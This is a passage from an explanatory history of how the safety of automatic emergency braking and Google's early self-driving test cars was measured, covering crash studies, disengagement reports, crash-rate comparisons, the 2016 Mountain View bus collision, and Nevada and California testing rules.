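This method could overstate the benefit of automatic braking, because a car that brakes hard and unexpectedly may be hit from behind more often. If the system cut striking crashes by 30% and raised the number of times the car was struck by 13%, the ratio would be 0.70 ÷ 1.13 = 0.62, the same as the published result. Fildes and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and could not rule it out.

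Differences between buyers can also inflate the estimate. Someone who chooses a car for its safety equipment may also leave a longer gap to the car ahead. That driver will rarely hit the car in front but will be hit from behind about as often as other people. Induced exposure corrects for how much people drive but not for how they drive, so the calculation attributes the effect of this driver's caution to the brakes. In *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2024) named the self-selection of buyers and the induced-exposure method itself as possible sources of inflated results. In their own earlier study of stability control, Fildes and colleagues found that the estimate was 30% higher if they ignored factors such as road conditions and vehicle size. They lacked the data to make similar corrections for automatic braking.

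The reduction in rear-end crashes was about the same on roads with limits above 60 km/h as on slower ones, though the system did not operate at high speed. Many rear-end crashes on fast roads may happen in slow queues, and the sample was too small to detect a modest difference. But the same pattern would appear if people who bought cars with the system were more cautious drivers, so the result is hard to interpret.

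Cars with automatic braking often have a collision warning too, and some systems prepare the brakes to respond faster when the driver presses the pedal. Comparing cars with and without the whole package therefore cannot show how much the automatic braking itself contributed, though this hardly matters to an insurer or a buyer.

### Pedestrians by day and by night

Pedestrian detection depends much more on trained classifiers, and evidence from traffic came later. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, a study by Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS, compared cars of the same models with and without the optional system. Two methods, one based on crashes per insured vehicle year and the other on induced exposure, gave reductions of 25–27% in pedestrian crashes and 29–30% in crashes with injuries.

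IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) describes a study of nearly 1,500 crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Cicchino knew enough about the circumstances of almost 650 of them to break down the results.

| Circumstances | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% |
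| Night, without lighting | none found |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | 32% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | 34% |
| Speed limit 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | none found |
| Car turning | none found |

With 650 crashes split up, some groups must have been small, so "none found" does not rule out a modest benefit. The split does help with the problem of cautious buyers. Cicchino adjusted for drivers' age and gender and for headlight quality, but could not measure caution. If caution explained the reduction in daylight, crashes should also have fallen somewhat on dark roads, because the same people drive there. Poor detection in the dark explains the pattern better.

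Track tests in the dark support this reading. The IIHS ran eight small SUVs through its pedestrian test on a covered track in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low beams. One car used only radar. The other seven generally performed worse than in daylight, by enough to turn a "superior" rating into "advanced" with high beams and "basic" with low beams. The radar-only car did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight performance was the worst of the eight.

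Neither better headlights nor an added radar reliably solved the problem. The two cars that performed worst with low beams both had headlights that the IIHS rated good. The two cars with only cameras did about as well as three of the cars that combined cameras with radar. The two best performers also used both sensors, so the differences probably came from the software or from how each maker used its sensors.

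About three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night, and IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) puts the share on unlit roads at more than a third. A system that doesn't work in the dark can therefore prevent a quarter of all pedestrian crashes but a much smaller share of the deaths. Volvo's 2010 system switched pedestrian detection off in darkness, and the later systems that Cicchino studied showed no benefit on unlit roads.

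Pedestrians also vary more than dummies do. Volvo had warned owners that its first system could not detect someone carrying a large object. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reported that the clothes people wear to be seen may make them harder for some systems to recognise. A person in such clothing could look unlike the examples used to train the classifier, or glare from reflective material could spoil the image, and tests with a dummy in ordinary clothes would not reveal either problem.

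### Does a published test make cars safer?

The IIHS can reasonably claim that its tests changed what carmakers sold. In 2019 it made an advanced or superior pedestrian rating a condition of its annual safety awards. Three in five of the cars it tested then offered pedestrian braking, and one in five earned the top rating. Two years later, nearly nine in ten models offered the system, and nearly half of the systems tested earned the top rating. Carmakers faced other pressures too, but the timing fits this claim, and the crash data show that the systems were worth having.

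In 2016 twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and the IIHS that they would fit automatic braking to at least 95% of their new vehicles, and by 2026 they had all done so. The agreement took its minimum braking requirement from the original "advanced" rating.

The case against relying on these tests is that carmakers know the target, the speeds and the lighting in advance, and have every reason to concentrate their effort there. The risk is greater with trained software, since engineers can raise the score by adding pictures of the dummy to the training set, without improving recognition of people. Even without intending to, a team that chooses between software versions by their test results will tend to keep whatever suits the test. *Re-evaluating Automatic Emergency Braking*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, argued that the systems had room for improvement in situations the safety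 tests left out.

Cicchino's results fit neither view completely. The IIHS test took place in daylight, yet the systems worked as well on artificially lit streets at night as they did in daylight, so carmakers had evidently not built systems that worked only under test conditions. But the benefit did not extend to unlit roads, fast roads or turns. These conditions are also physically harder, so the lack of tests for them cannot fully explain the result.

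Most of the evidence compares cars that have an automatic braking system with cars that don't. Comparing the crash rates of cars with superior and basic ratings would be more informative. If a higher score brought no further reduction in crashes, the extra points would mostly reflect performance on the test.

Testers can meanwhile make their tests harder. The IIHS added a night-time pedestrian test and in 2024 replaced its original vehicle test with one run at higher speeds that also uses a motorcycle and a lorry trailer as targets. David Aylor, who manages the institute's tests, said in 2022 that the systems that did best in the dark were too new to appear in the crash study, and that some makers might already be improving their systems. This suggests that broader tests do lead makers to improve their systems, though only crash data from newer cars can confirm it.

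### The American rule of 2024

In May 2024 NHTSA made automatic braking, which it had previously recommended, a legal requirement. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that new cars and light trucks would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They would also have to brake when a collision was imminent, at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Most carmakers had until September 2029 to comply.

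Requiring a car to avoid a collision completely at 62 mph is far stricter than the early ratings. To stop for a stationary vehicle, a car travelling at speed v with deceleration a must start braking at least v ÷ 2a seconds before it would hit. With hard braking of 0.9 g, that is 0.6 seconds at 25 mph and 1.6 seconds at 62 mph, when the vehicle ahead is still 43 metres away. Volvo had limited false braking by waiting as long as possible to brake, but a system that must avoid contact at high speed has to brake earlier.

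Carmakers objected to the rule as soon as it appeared. In November 2024 the regulator made small changes, including correcting an error in one of the pedestrian tests, and rejected the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). John Bozzella, the president of the industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. In January 2025 the group asked a federal court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reconsidered the rule.

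On 24 November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites as a reason the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worried that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles.

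Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found it odd that the same department was speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. Nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, so the two-year delay would mainly affect how well it must work. The new tests found weaknesses at high speed and in low light, where Cicchino had found no benefit in traffic, and the delay would postpone any legal requirement to fix them.

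NHTSA also asked for data on false braking, which could become more common under a standard that rewards early braking. The latest complaints come largely from lorry drivers, whose vehicles the rule does not cover. Land Line, a magazine for truckers, reports that drivers blamed false braking on overpass shadows and guardrails along bends. Carpenter and colleagues had recorded similar triggers more than 15 years earlier. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks had stopped completely in a travel lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026.

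## Google's test cars and the disengagement record, 2009–2015

Starting in 2009, Google tested cars that drove whole trips on public roads, mostly around its headquarters in Mountain View, California, with a safety driver at the wheel. California later required companies to report how often these drivers had to take over, but each company largely decided for itself which takeovers to count. Journalists and campaigners used the figures to judge how good each company's cars were.

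### From desert races to city streets

Several of the project's leaders had taken part in races organised by DARPA, the agency that had paid for much of ALVINN. In 2005 DARPA offered $2 million for the fastest driverless run over a desert course, and Stanford University's Stanley, a converted Volkswagen Touareg, won. Five lasers on its roof measured the shape of the ground, but their range was too short for high speeds. A camera could cover the ground up to 80 metres ahead, but its images didn't directly show whether the ground was flat.

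Stanley's software combined laser and camera data by learning what ground that the lasers had just found drivable looked like to the camera, then searching the rest of the picture for similar ground. The lasers supplied the labels, as the human driver's steering had done for ALVINN, and the software kept learning as the surface and the light changed. If it could not find at least 40 metres of drivable ground ahead, the car slowed down. The team also tuned the software with recordings of people driving, which made it less likely to mistake shadows for obstacles.

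DARPA had closed the course to traffic, so Stanley only had to separate drivable ground from everything else. A second race in 2007 took place on the closed streets of a former air base, with other vehicles but no pedestrians. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started Google's project. Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007, later ran it.

### How the street system worked

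By autumn 2015 Google had 23 Lexus SUVs and 25 small prototypes of its own design. Vision Systems Design's *Google self-driving car collides with bus in minor accident* (2016) describes a laser unit on the roof and cameras around the outside. The laser unit sends out short pulses of light and times their reflections. The distance to whatever reflected a pulse is

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2,

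so a pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away. The unit spins and repeats this measurement many thousands of times a second, building up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar adds the speed of other vehicles, which it measures directly, and copes better with rain and fog. The cameras supply colour, which the car needs for traffic lights.

The cars also relied on detailed maps. People first drove Google's cars along each street to record the kerbs, lane markings and traffic lights in three dimensions. A test car then found its position by matching its laser measurements to the map. The software could treat anything the sensors detected that was not on the map as a possible road user or obstacle, and it used the map to work out where in the camera image to look for a traffic light. Unlike RALPH, it did not have to find the road afresh in every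 image, because the map already gave the road's location. But the cars could drive themselves only where Google had made a map, as *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015) pointed out.

Trained classifiers labelled the objects in the sensor data as cars, cyclists or pedestrians and recognised whether a traffic light was red or green. Other software predicted where each object would go over the next few seconds. A planning program, written mostly by hand, then chose a path and a speed that obeyed traffic law and kept the car clear of where the objects were predicted to go. The design followed the common industrial pattern of trained perception and hand-written control, but on a far larger scale. Google published little about the software, so outsiders could not tell exactly how much of each stage was learned from examples.

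According to Dixit, Chand and Nair, transport researchers at UNSW Australia, the companies deliberately chose safety drivers who were not software engineers, trained them on hazards such as simulated rain, and told them to take control whenever they felt it necessary.

### What Google reported in December 2015

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, started by the system or by the safety driver. California's testing permits required companies to report each year the disengagements in which the technology failed or the driver had to take over immediately for safety. Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015 and 424,331 miles (682,900 km) of automated driving. According to the trade magazine Government Technology, the system detected a failure and handed over control in 272 cases, and the driver took over for safety in another 69. The failures included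 broken wires and odd sensor readings as well as software faults. Google calculated that in 13 of the 69 cases the car would otherwise have touched something.

Dividing the mileage by each count gives the main rates.

| Event | Number | Miles per event | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported disengagements | 341 | 1,244 | 0.80 |
| Failures detected by the system | 272 | 1,560 | 0.64 |
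| Takeovers by the driver for safety | 69 | 6,150 | 0.16 |
| Takeovers that prevented a predicted contact | 13 | 32,641 | 0.03 |

The last rate is the most relevant to safety and the least certain. If such events occur independently, a count of 13 gives a 95% confidence interval of one event per 61,000 miles to one per 19,000 miles.

Google attributed 119 of the 341 disengagements (35%) to perception, meaning that the software had failed to detect something or had misidentified it. These occurred on average once every 3,566 miles. The count includes only errors that the system or the driver noticed, so it probably leaves out cases where the classifier missed a pedestrian who was never in the car's way.

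Google also reported rapid improvement, from 785 miles per disengagement in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 a year later. The reporting period ended on 30 November, so the later figure covers only two months. At Google's average monthly mileage, that would have meant about a dozen disengagements, few enough for chance to change the rate by a third. Chance is unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold improvement, but a change in the roads used or in the system's settings could account for part of it.

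### How quickly the drivers responded

Google's drivers took control an average of 0.84 seconds after the system alerted them to do so. In that time a car travels about 9 metres at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 24 metres at 65 mph (105 km/h). California measured the time from the alert, so the figure leaves out any time the software took to detect the problem. It also excludes takeovers that drivers started without an alert, in which nothing marked when the danger began.

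Dixit and colleagues found almost the same average reaction time, 0.83 seconds, for Google and Mercedes-Benz. An earlier study had measured 0.82 seconds for people braking in test vehicles and about 0.27 seconds more when they drove their own cars. The Google figure therefore describes trained employees who were watching the road for faults, and is little guide to how quickly a customer who has stopped paying attention would react.

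Response times also grew slightly as a company's cars covered more miles. Dixit and colleagues suggested that this was because drivers had come to trust the system. The correlation was 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation in response times. Trust may well have played a part, but the data would also fit many other explanations.

They also attributed a stronger correlation, 0.73, between the monthly rates of automatic and manual disengagements to trust, suggesting that drivers who had seen frequent failures stepped in more readily. However, only Google and Mercedes-Benz separated automatic from manual disengagements, and Mercedes-Benz reported hundreds of times as many per mile as Google. Combining data from two such different companies can produce a high correlation even if trust has no effect. Software improvements would also make the rates correlate by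 reducing both at once.

### Deciding what would have happened

Google's drivers took over far more often than the 69 times the company reported. The journalist Harris wrote in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that Google acknowledged many thousands of takeovers a year. Most were precautions, and Google left them out of its count. To decide which takeovers to report, engineers replayed the situation in a simulator with the recorded traffic and the software still in control. They counted the takeover if the car would have behaved unsafely.

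A simulator can continue the scene past the point where the human took over, which is not possible with the record of RALPH's drive to San Diego or Mobileye's replays of recorded video.

A simulation of what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over has to include events that never took place. Once the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, the recording no longer shows how other people would have reacted, so a model must predict whether a cyclist swerves or the driver behind brakes. If the model makes people too alert, the simulation shows near misses where there would have been collisions, and if it makes them too passive, the reverse. The company's software for the car and its simulator could also share the same wrong assumption about how people behave, and the simulation would then show the car's mistake as correct behavior. California did not require anyone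 outside the company to repeat the simulations.

The 56 safety takeovers without a predicted contact also matter, because whether an error led to a predicted contact depended partly on who was nearby. According to Dixit and colleagues, these takeovers involved errors such as misperceiving traffic lights, failing to give way to pedestrians and cyclists, and breaking traffic laws. A car that would have run a red light at an empty junction belongs in this group, but the same error would have counted as a predicted contact if a lorry had been on the crossing road.

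The following year's report covered 635,868 miles in California and came from Waymo, the company that Google's project became in December 2016. Harris counted 124 disengagements, or 0.2 per 1,000 miles, and nine predicted contacts, one for every 70,652 miles. The rate of predicted contacts was less than half the earlier one, but the two years together had only 22. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would still produce an improvement at least this large about one time in 18.

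### Why the figures could not rank companies

A car hands over control when some measure of trouble passes a threshold that engineers have set. Google stressed in its report that it did not aim to minimise disengagements during testing. It set the system to hand over readily so that engineers could study each case. A company that wanted fewer disengagements could raise the threshold and let the car continue in doubtful situations, but this might make the car more dangerous.

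Google's figures at least came from one company using one method. The following rates come from the other companies' reports for the same period, which Government Technology listed beside Google's.

| Company | Automated miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 424,331 | 341 | 0.80 |
| Volkswagen | 14,945 | 260 | 17 |
| Delphi | 16,662 | 405 | 24 |
| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 71 |
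| Bosch | 935 | 625 | 668 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,337 | 967 | 723 |
| Tesla | not stated | 0 | cannot be calculated |

These disengagement rates did not measure safety. If they had, Google's cars would have been 900 times as safe as those of Mercedes-Benz. Tesla reported no disengagements, which Harris thought meant either that its cars were flawless or that it had not tested them on California's public roads. A year later Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles. Nearly all of them involved four cars on one long weekend in October 2016, when the company may have been filming a promotional video.

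The companies also used their permits for different purposes. Google tested the same general system every day, mostly on suburban streets. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Harris that a few miles with many disengagements suggested that engineers were occasionally taking out a local car to collect data for one project. An engineer testing a new lane-change program may switch off the automation after every attempt. Honda and Volkswagen held permits in 2016 but drove no automated miles on California's public roads. Uber was testing in Arizona and Pennsylvania, which did not require disengagement reports.

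Dixit and colleagues reported averages of 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Google and 980 for Mercedes-Benz, but dividing total disengagements by total miles gives 0.80 and 723. They may have averaged the monthly rates, which gives a month with little driving as much weight as a busy one.

John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog argued that 272 failures and 69 interventions in 15 months showed why cars still needed a steering wheel and a licensed driver, both of which Google proposed to remove. This was reasonable for the software of 2015, because people still had to step in regularly, and the argument did not depend on comparing companies. Walker Smith noted that the figures did not show whether the car could have dealt with the failures it detected on its own, for example by pulling over. If it could, many of the 272 handovers would have been harmless in a car without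 a driver.

### Crash rates and the crashes nobody reports

Crashes seem a more objective measure than disengagements, since a company has less room to decide whether one has happened. But Robohub's *Automated vehicle crashes* (2015) warned that crash numbers needed context, including where each company tested and when its drivers intervened. Two research groups compared Google's crash rate with that of ordinary drivers and reached opposite results from almost the same crashes.

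Schoettle and Sivak, at the University of Michigan, counted 11 crashes in 1,214,626 automated miles, or 9.1 per million. Google had driven 99% of those miles and had all 11 crashes. The national rate for ordinary vehicles was 1.9 per million miles, but that figure included only crashes reported to the police, whereas California required test companies to report every crash. Government estimates suggested that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 24% of those with injuries went unreported. To correct for this, they divided each reported rate by the share that people do report:

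estimated true rate = reported rate ÷ (1 − unreported share).

The correction raised the national rate to 4.1 crashes per million miles, still less than half the rate for the automated cars. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped slightly, at 3.5 to 4.7 for ordinary vehicles and 4.5 to 16.3 for the automated ones. Schoettle and Sivak concluded that the automated cars' true rate might even be lower than the rate for ordinary vehicles.

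Overlapping intervals are a weak test, though. At 4.1 crashes per million miles, the cars should have had about five crashes, and chance would produce 11 or more only about once in 75 trials. A difference in what each side counted as a crash is a more likely explanation than chance alone.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (2016), a Virginia Tech study that Google commissioned, sorted Google's crashes by severity. The scale came from an earlier project that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and other instruments. Level 1 included crashes with injuries, airbag deployment or a need for towing. Level 2 covered crashes that caused at least $1,500 in damage, which people would normally be expected to report, and Level 3 covered minor contacts.

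In *Safety on City Streets*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues counted two Level 1 crashes, two Level 2 crashes and seven Level 3 crashes for Google's cars. The rate was 8.7 per million miles for all 11 crashes and 3.2 for the four in Levels 1 and 2. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016) compared the 3.2 with a national estimate of 4.2, which allowed for unreported crashes, so Google's cars now had the lower rate.

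Leaving out the minor contacts was sensible, because the national estimate also leaves out most such contacts. But a rate based on four crashes is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 8.1 per million miles, so the true rate could be well below the national one or nearly twice as high. The institute acknowledged that it could not draw a firm conclusion about serious crashes.

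The national crash rate is also uncertain. Blanco and colleagues listed three estimates of how many crashes go unreported. If we adjust the reported rate of 1.9 by each estimate, using Schoettle and Sivak's national shares of injury and damage-only crashes, we get very different benchmarks.

| Estimate | Injury crashes unreported | Damage-only crashes unreported | National crashes per million miles |
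|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 35% | 2.7 |
| Middle | 25% | 60% | 4.1 |
| High | 72% | 93% | 21 |

Google's crash rate of 3.2 is worse than the first benchmark and better than the other two. Blanco and colleagues thought the low estimate was probably too low and the high one probably too high. Even so, the result depends largely on which benchmark is used. Dixit and colleagues compared one crash per 47,148 miles for Google with one per 2.07 million miles in California Highway Patrol records, which would make Google's crash rate 44 times as high. They warned that the patrol's figure covered only certain main roads, while test companies had to report crashes on every road.

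The firmest result was that Google's cars had fewer minor contacts, with 5.5 per million miles against 18.6 for the volunteers' cars, which had 633 in 34 million miles. The difference is too large to be due to chance. About 60% of the volunteers' minor crashes were road departures, a category that includes many scraped kerbs, and a car with a precise map of the kerb rarely scrapes it. Without the road departures, the volunteers' rate falls to about 7.4 per million, much closer to Google's. The advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from staying on the road, and much less from dealing with other traffic.

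Neither study found the automated car at fault in any of the 11 crashes. In eight crashes the car was stationary or moving at no more than 5 mph, and eight were rear-end collisions. A car that brakes unexpectedly may still make such collisions more likely, even if it is not legally at fault. Schoettle told Government Technology that drivers around Mountain View tried to get in front of Google's cars because they feared an unexpected stop.

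Both comparisons also measured the car and its safety driver together. Google's simulations predicted that, without driver intervention, 13 more contacts would have occurred in 424,331 miles, or 31 per million miles, more than three times the actual crash rate. Some of these contacts might have been trivial, but a comparison with human drivers that ignores them makes the software look safer than it was. Google's drivers also drove manually for about 43% of the cars' total distance, and Google did not disclose why. If they tended to switch the automation off in difficult places, the automated miles were easier than average.

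### The bus in Mountain View

On 14 February 2016 one of the Lexus cars caused a crash while driving itself. DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016) reports that the car was on a wide boulevard in Mountain View, preparing to turn right, when it detected sandbags around a storm drain. The lane was wide enough for two lines of traffic, and the car had moved to the right-hand side. To get past the sandbags it had to move back towards the middle, where a public bus was approaching from behind. Video that CBS News published shows the car edging into the path of the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph (24 km/h). The car hit the side of the bus.

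Nobody was hurt, though the Lexus needed a tow truck. Google accepted part of the responsibility. The transit agency concluded from the footage that the bus driver was not responsible, according to an Associated Press report in the AI Incident Database.

According to the project's head, the car had detected the bus and tracked it. The software then predicted that the bus would slow down and let the car in, and the planning program chose a path that was safe if the prediction was right. In an example with invented distances, a bus 15 metres behind at 15 mph can stop in time by braking gently, at 1.5 m/s². If it doesn't brake, it covers the 15 metres in 2.2 seconds, while a car creeping forward at 2 mph moves two metres, enough to put a corner into the bus's path. The same measurements can therefore lead to an easy merge or a collision, depending on what the bus driver decides.

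Google said that the safety driver had seen the bus in the mirror and had also expected it to slow, which explains why nobody took over. Safety drivers are good at catching errors that a person would notice, such as a missed red light, but poor at catching an assumption that they share with the system. Because the system had detected no failure and the driver had seen no reason to intervene, there was no disengagement before the crash, and a count of disengagements would not have revealed the error.

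In its 2015 report, Google attributed only 8 of its 341 disengagements to wrong predictions of what other road users would do, and 119 to perception. Prediction errors may have been rare, or they may have been harder to notice, because a wrong prediction looks reasonable until the other driver does something else.

After the crash, Google changed its software to predict that buses and other large vehicles would give way less often. Like the patches that Pomerleau painted into ALVINN's training pictures, the change corrected a failure that engineers had already seen and understood.

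### California abandons the count

California required disengagement reports for more than a decade. On 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules that replace them, some of which take effect in stages. The department said in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights" because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with serious failures. Companies had lobbied for the change, which also reduces their work.

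A company must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds hard braking and vehicles immobilised in traffic to the required data, and extends collision reporting. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the exact duties depend on the permit type and whether the vehicle needs a driver.

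The narrower definition removes much of the noise, but someone at the company must still decide whether a takeover was a response to a failure. Cases like the Mountain View bus are the hardest to classify, because every component worked and only the prediction was wrong. If a test driver had braked in time, the company could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned. Hard-braking data might reveal some of these cases.

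Companies must also report the miles their vehicles travel. The IIHS had said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the lack of such a requirement made it harder to compare automated cars with human drivers, because crash rates can't be calculated without mileage.

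## Driving tests and permits: how Nevada and California let the cars onto the road

Google had been testing its cars on public roads for about two years when Nevada passed the first state law on automated driving in June 2011. The company had lobbied for the law, arguing that automated cars would be safer than human drivers, according to Physics Today's *Self-driving cars get the go-ahead in Nevada* (2011). The bill passed by 36 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 20 to 1 in the Senate (LegiScan's *NV AB511* (2011)). Legislators left the safety standards to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses human drivers.

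### Ten thousand miles and a demonstration

Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) took effect on 1 March 2012. Before testing in Nevada, a company had to prove that its cars had driven at least 10,000 miles (16,000 km) under automation. It also had to demonstrate the technology to officials and convince them that the cars could handle each area where it planned to drive. It had to post a bond of $1 million to $3 million, depending on the number of cars, and keep two trained people in each car during tests, one of them in a position to take full control.

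Some companies had asked for detailed technical tests like those carmakers already used. The department replied that it lacked the expertise and qualifications to write them, and there were no federal standards for automated cars that it could adopt. Officials therefore asked for evidence they could check without judging the software.

Nevada DMV's *Agency Draft of Proposed Regulation R084-11* (2011) required the 10,000 miles but no variety in the driving. The final rules also required driving in different kinds of weather, on different kinds of road, and at different times of day and night. This was an improvement, because trained software can fail in unfamiliar conditions however far it has driven in familiar ones.

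Driving 10,000 miles showed little about whether a car was safe. Schoettle and Sivak estimated that ordinary vehicles had 4.1 crashes per million miles. A car with ten times that crash rate would still have about a two-in-three chance of covering 10,000 miles without a crash. A company could also combine the miles of several cars and change the software along the way.

### The Las Vegas test

Nevada's officials examined Google's car, a Toyota Prius, in Las Vegas on 1 May 2012. Harris reconstructed the drive in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*, using the examiners' log and emails obtained under freedom-of-information law. Google chose the route, which it had already mapped, and the DMV agreed to it. Google also limited the road and weather conditions for the test.

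Chris Urmson was the safety driver, and another Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, sat beside him. The examiners in the back were Bruce Breslow, the head of the DMV, and Nancy Wojcik, who was in charge of testing and licensing. The drive covered 22 km. For each situation on their form, the examiners marked whether the car drove by itself, needed some help from Urmson or handed over control completely.

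| Situation | What the examiners recorded |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossings | Stopped for pedestrians; "extra cautious" |
| Joining a motorway | Merged smoothly, up to the speed limit |
| Traffic lights | "Perhaps overly cautious" approaching some |
| Cyclist weaving in front of the car | Backed off, then passed safely |
| Pedestrian running across the street | Anticipated correctly |
| Road partly blocked by construction | Switched between automated and manual modes, then braked to a halt; Urmson took over |
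| Some turns | Needed the driver's help; circumstances not noted |
| Roundabouts, railway crossings, unpaved roads, school zones, shopping centres | No test |

After another drive in Carson City, a DMV committee approved the licence, and the Prius received its special number plates on 4 May. Google's engineers had taken control twice during the Las Vegas test, and the rules still required two people in the car. Popular Science's *Nevada Issues a Driver’s License to Google’s Self-Driving Car* (2012) nevertheless reported that the car had had to drive "flawlessly" and could now drive on public roads with no human intervention.

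Google had told the department that roundabouts were particularly difficult. Breslow wrote to colleagues that they could not fail an applicant over a traffic circle if the applicant said its car couldn't yet handle one. This is reasonable if the permission also excludes roundabouts, because the test can then cover the car's whole operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. But Nevada's rules limited testing by geographic area, and an approved area could contain a roundabout. Google also assured the department in writing that its cars could operate safely at roundabouts and had coped with rain in California, but the Las Vegas test checked neither claim.

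### What a short drive can establish

A human driving test is also short and covers only a few situations. It works as well as it does because the examiner can assume the candidate already knows a lot about the world. A candidate who stops for one pedestrian will recognise another in a carnival costume, and knows without any driver training that a child may follow a ball into the road. The test checks what a person of driving age may still lack, mainly control of the car and knowledge of the rules. New drivers still crash more often than experienced ones.

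An examiner can't presume any of this of a trained system. ALVINN drove four miles of motorway before swerving at a bridge, where concrete barriers stood in place of the roadside grass it had been trained on. An examiner whose test ended before the bridge would have had no reason to fail it. A test is especially unlikely to reveal this kind of weakness if the applicant has chosen and mapped the route, because the car will tend to meet conditions similar to those its developers have already seen.

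Rare errors are also hard to catch in so short a distance. If a fault appears at random once every D kilometres on average, the chance that a drive of d kilometres will reveal it is

P = 1 − exp(−d ÷ D).

A 22 km drive, the length of the Las Vegas test, has about a 2% chance of revealing a fault that appears once every 1,000 km. That fault rate would be alarming in any car. By Google's count in 2015, its drivers prevented a predicted contact about once every 52,500 km. At that rate, about one in 2,400 drives as long as the Las Vegas test would include such a case.

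The best defence of Nevada's test is that it only allowed Google to keep testing with two trained people aboard. The drive at least showed that the car handled ordinary traffic and that Urmson could take over at the roadworks. The same regulation was more permissive about cars for sale. It allowed a car to drive with nobody in it if a certificate stated that the car could do so and could obey traffic law. The manufacturer could issue this certificate itself, and the regulation prescribed no driving test for it.

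### California's rules for test drivers

California's governor signed a similar law on 25 September 2012 (California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012)). Google supported the bill and hosted the signing at its headquarters, according to *Automated Vehicles Update* by CEI, a think tank that opposed the law. California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) allowed a company to test if it had $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover and kept a driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Before the public could use the cars, the state's DMV had to be satisfied that they were "safe to operate on public roads", but the law did not define "safe". The DMV had until January 2015 to write the rules and could require a driver in the car.

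Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reproduces California's testing rules, which took effect in September 2014. Unlike Nevada's, they required neither a demonstration nor a minimum mileage. A company first had to test its cars under controlled conditions that matched the roads it planned to use as closely as practicable, and then decide for itself whether the cars were safe enough. A $150 fee covered ten cars and twenty drivers.

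The rules were much more specific about the person at the wheel. Test drivers needed three years with a licence, no more than one penalty point, no at-fault crash that had injured or killed someone, and ten years without a conviction for drink- or drug-driving. The company had to teach them the limits of its technology and give them practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The department had long experience of judging drivers' records, and these conditions put most of the responsibility for safety on the driver. Companies also had to report within ten days any crash that caused injury or damage, and to submit annual disengagement reports, which journalists later used to compare the companies.

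### The draft of December 2015

The California DMV published draft rules for public use on 16 December 2015, almost a year late. Its *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015) set out the main conditions. Every car would need a licensed driver with a special certificate, who would monitor it at all times and be responsible for its traffic offences. Manufacturers would receive three-year permits, could lease cars to the public but not sell them, and would report on the cars' performance every month. An independent organisation would test each model on the road.

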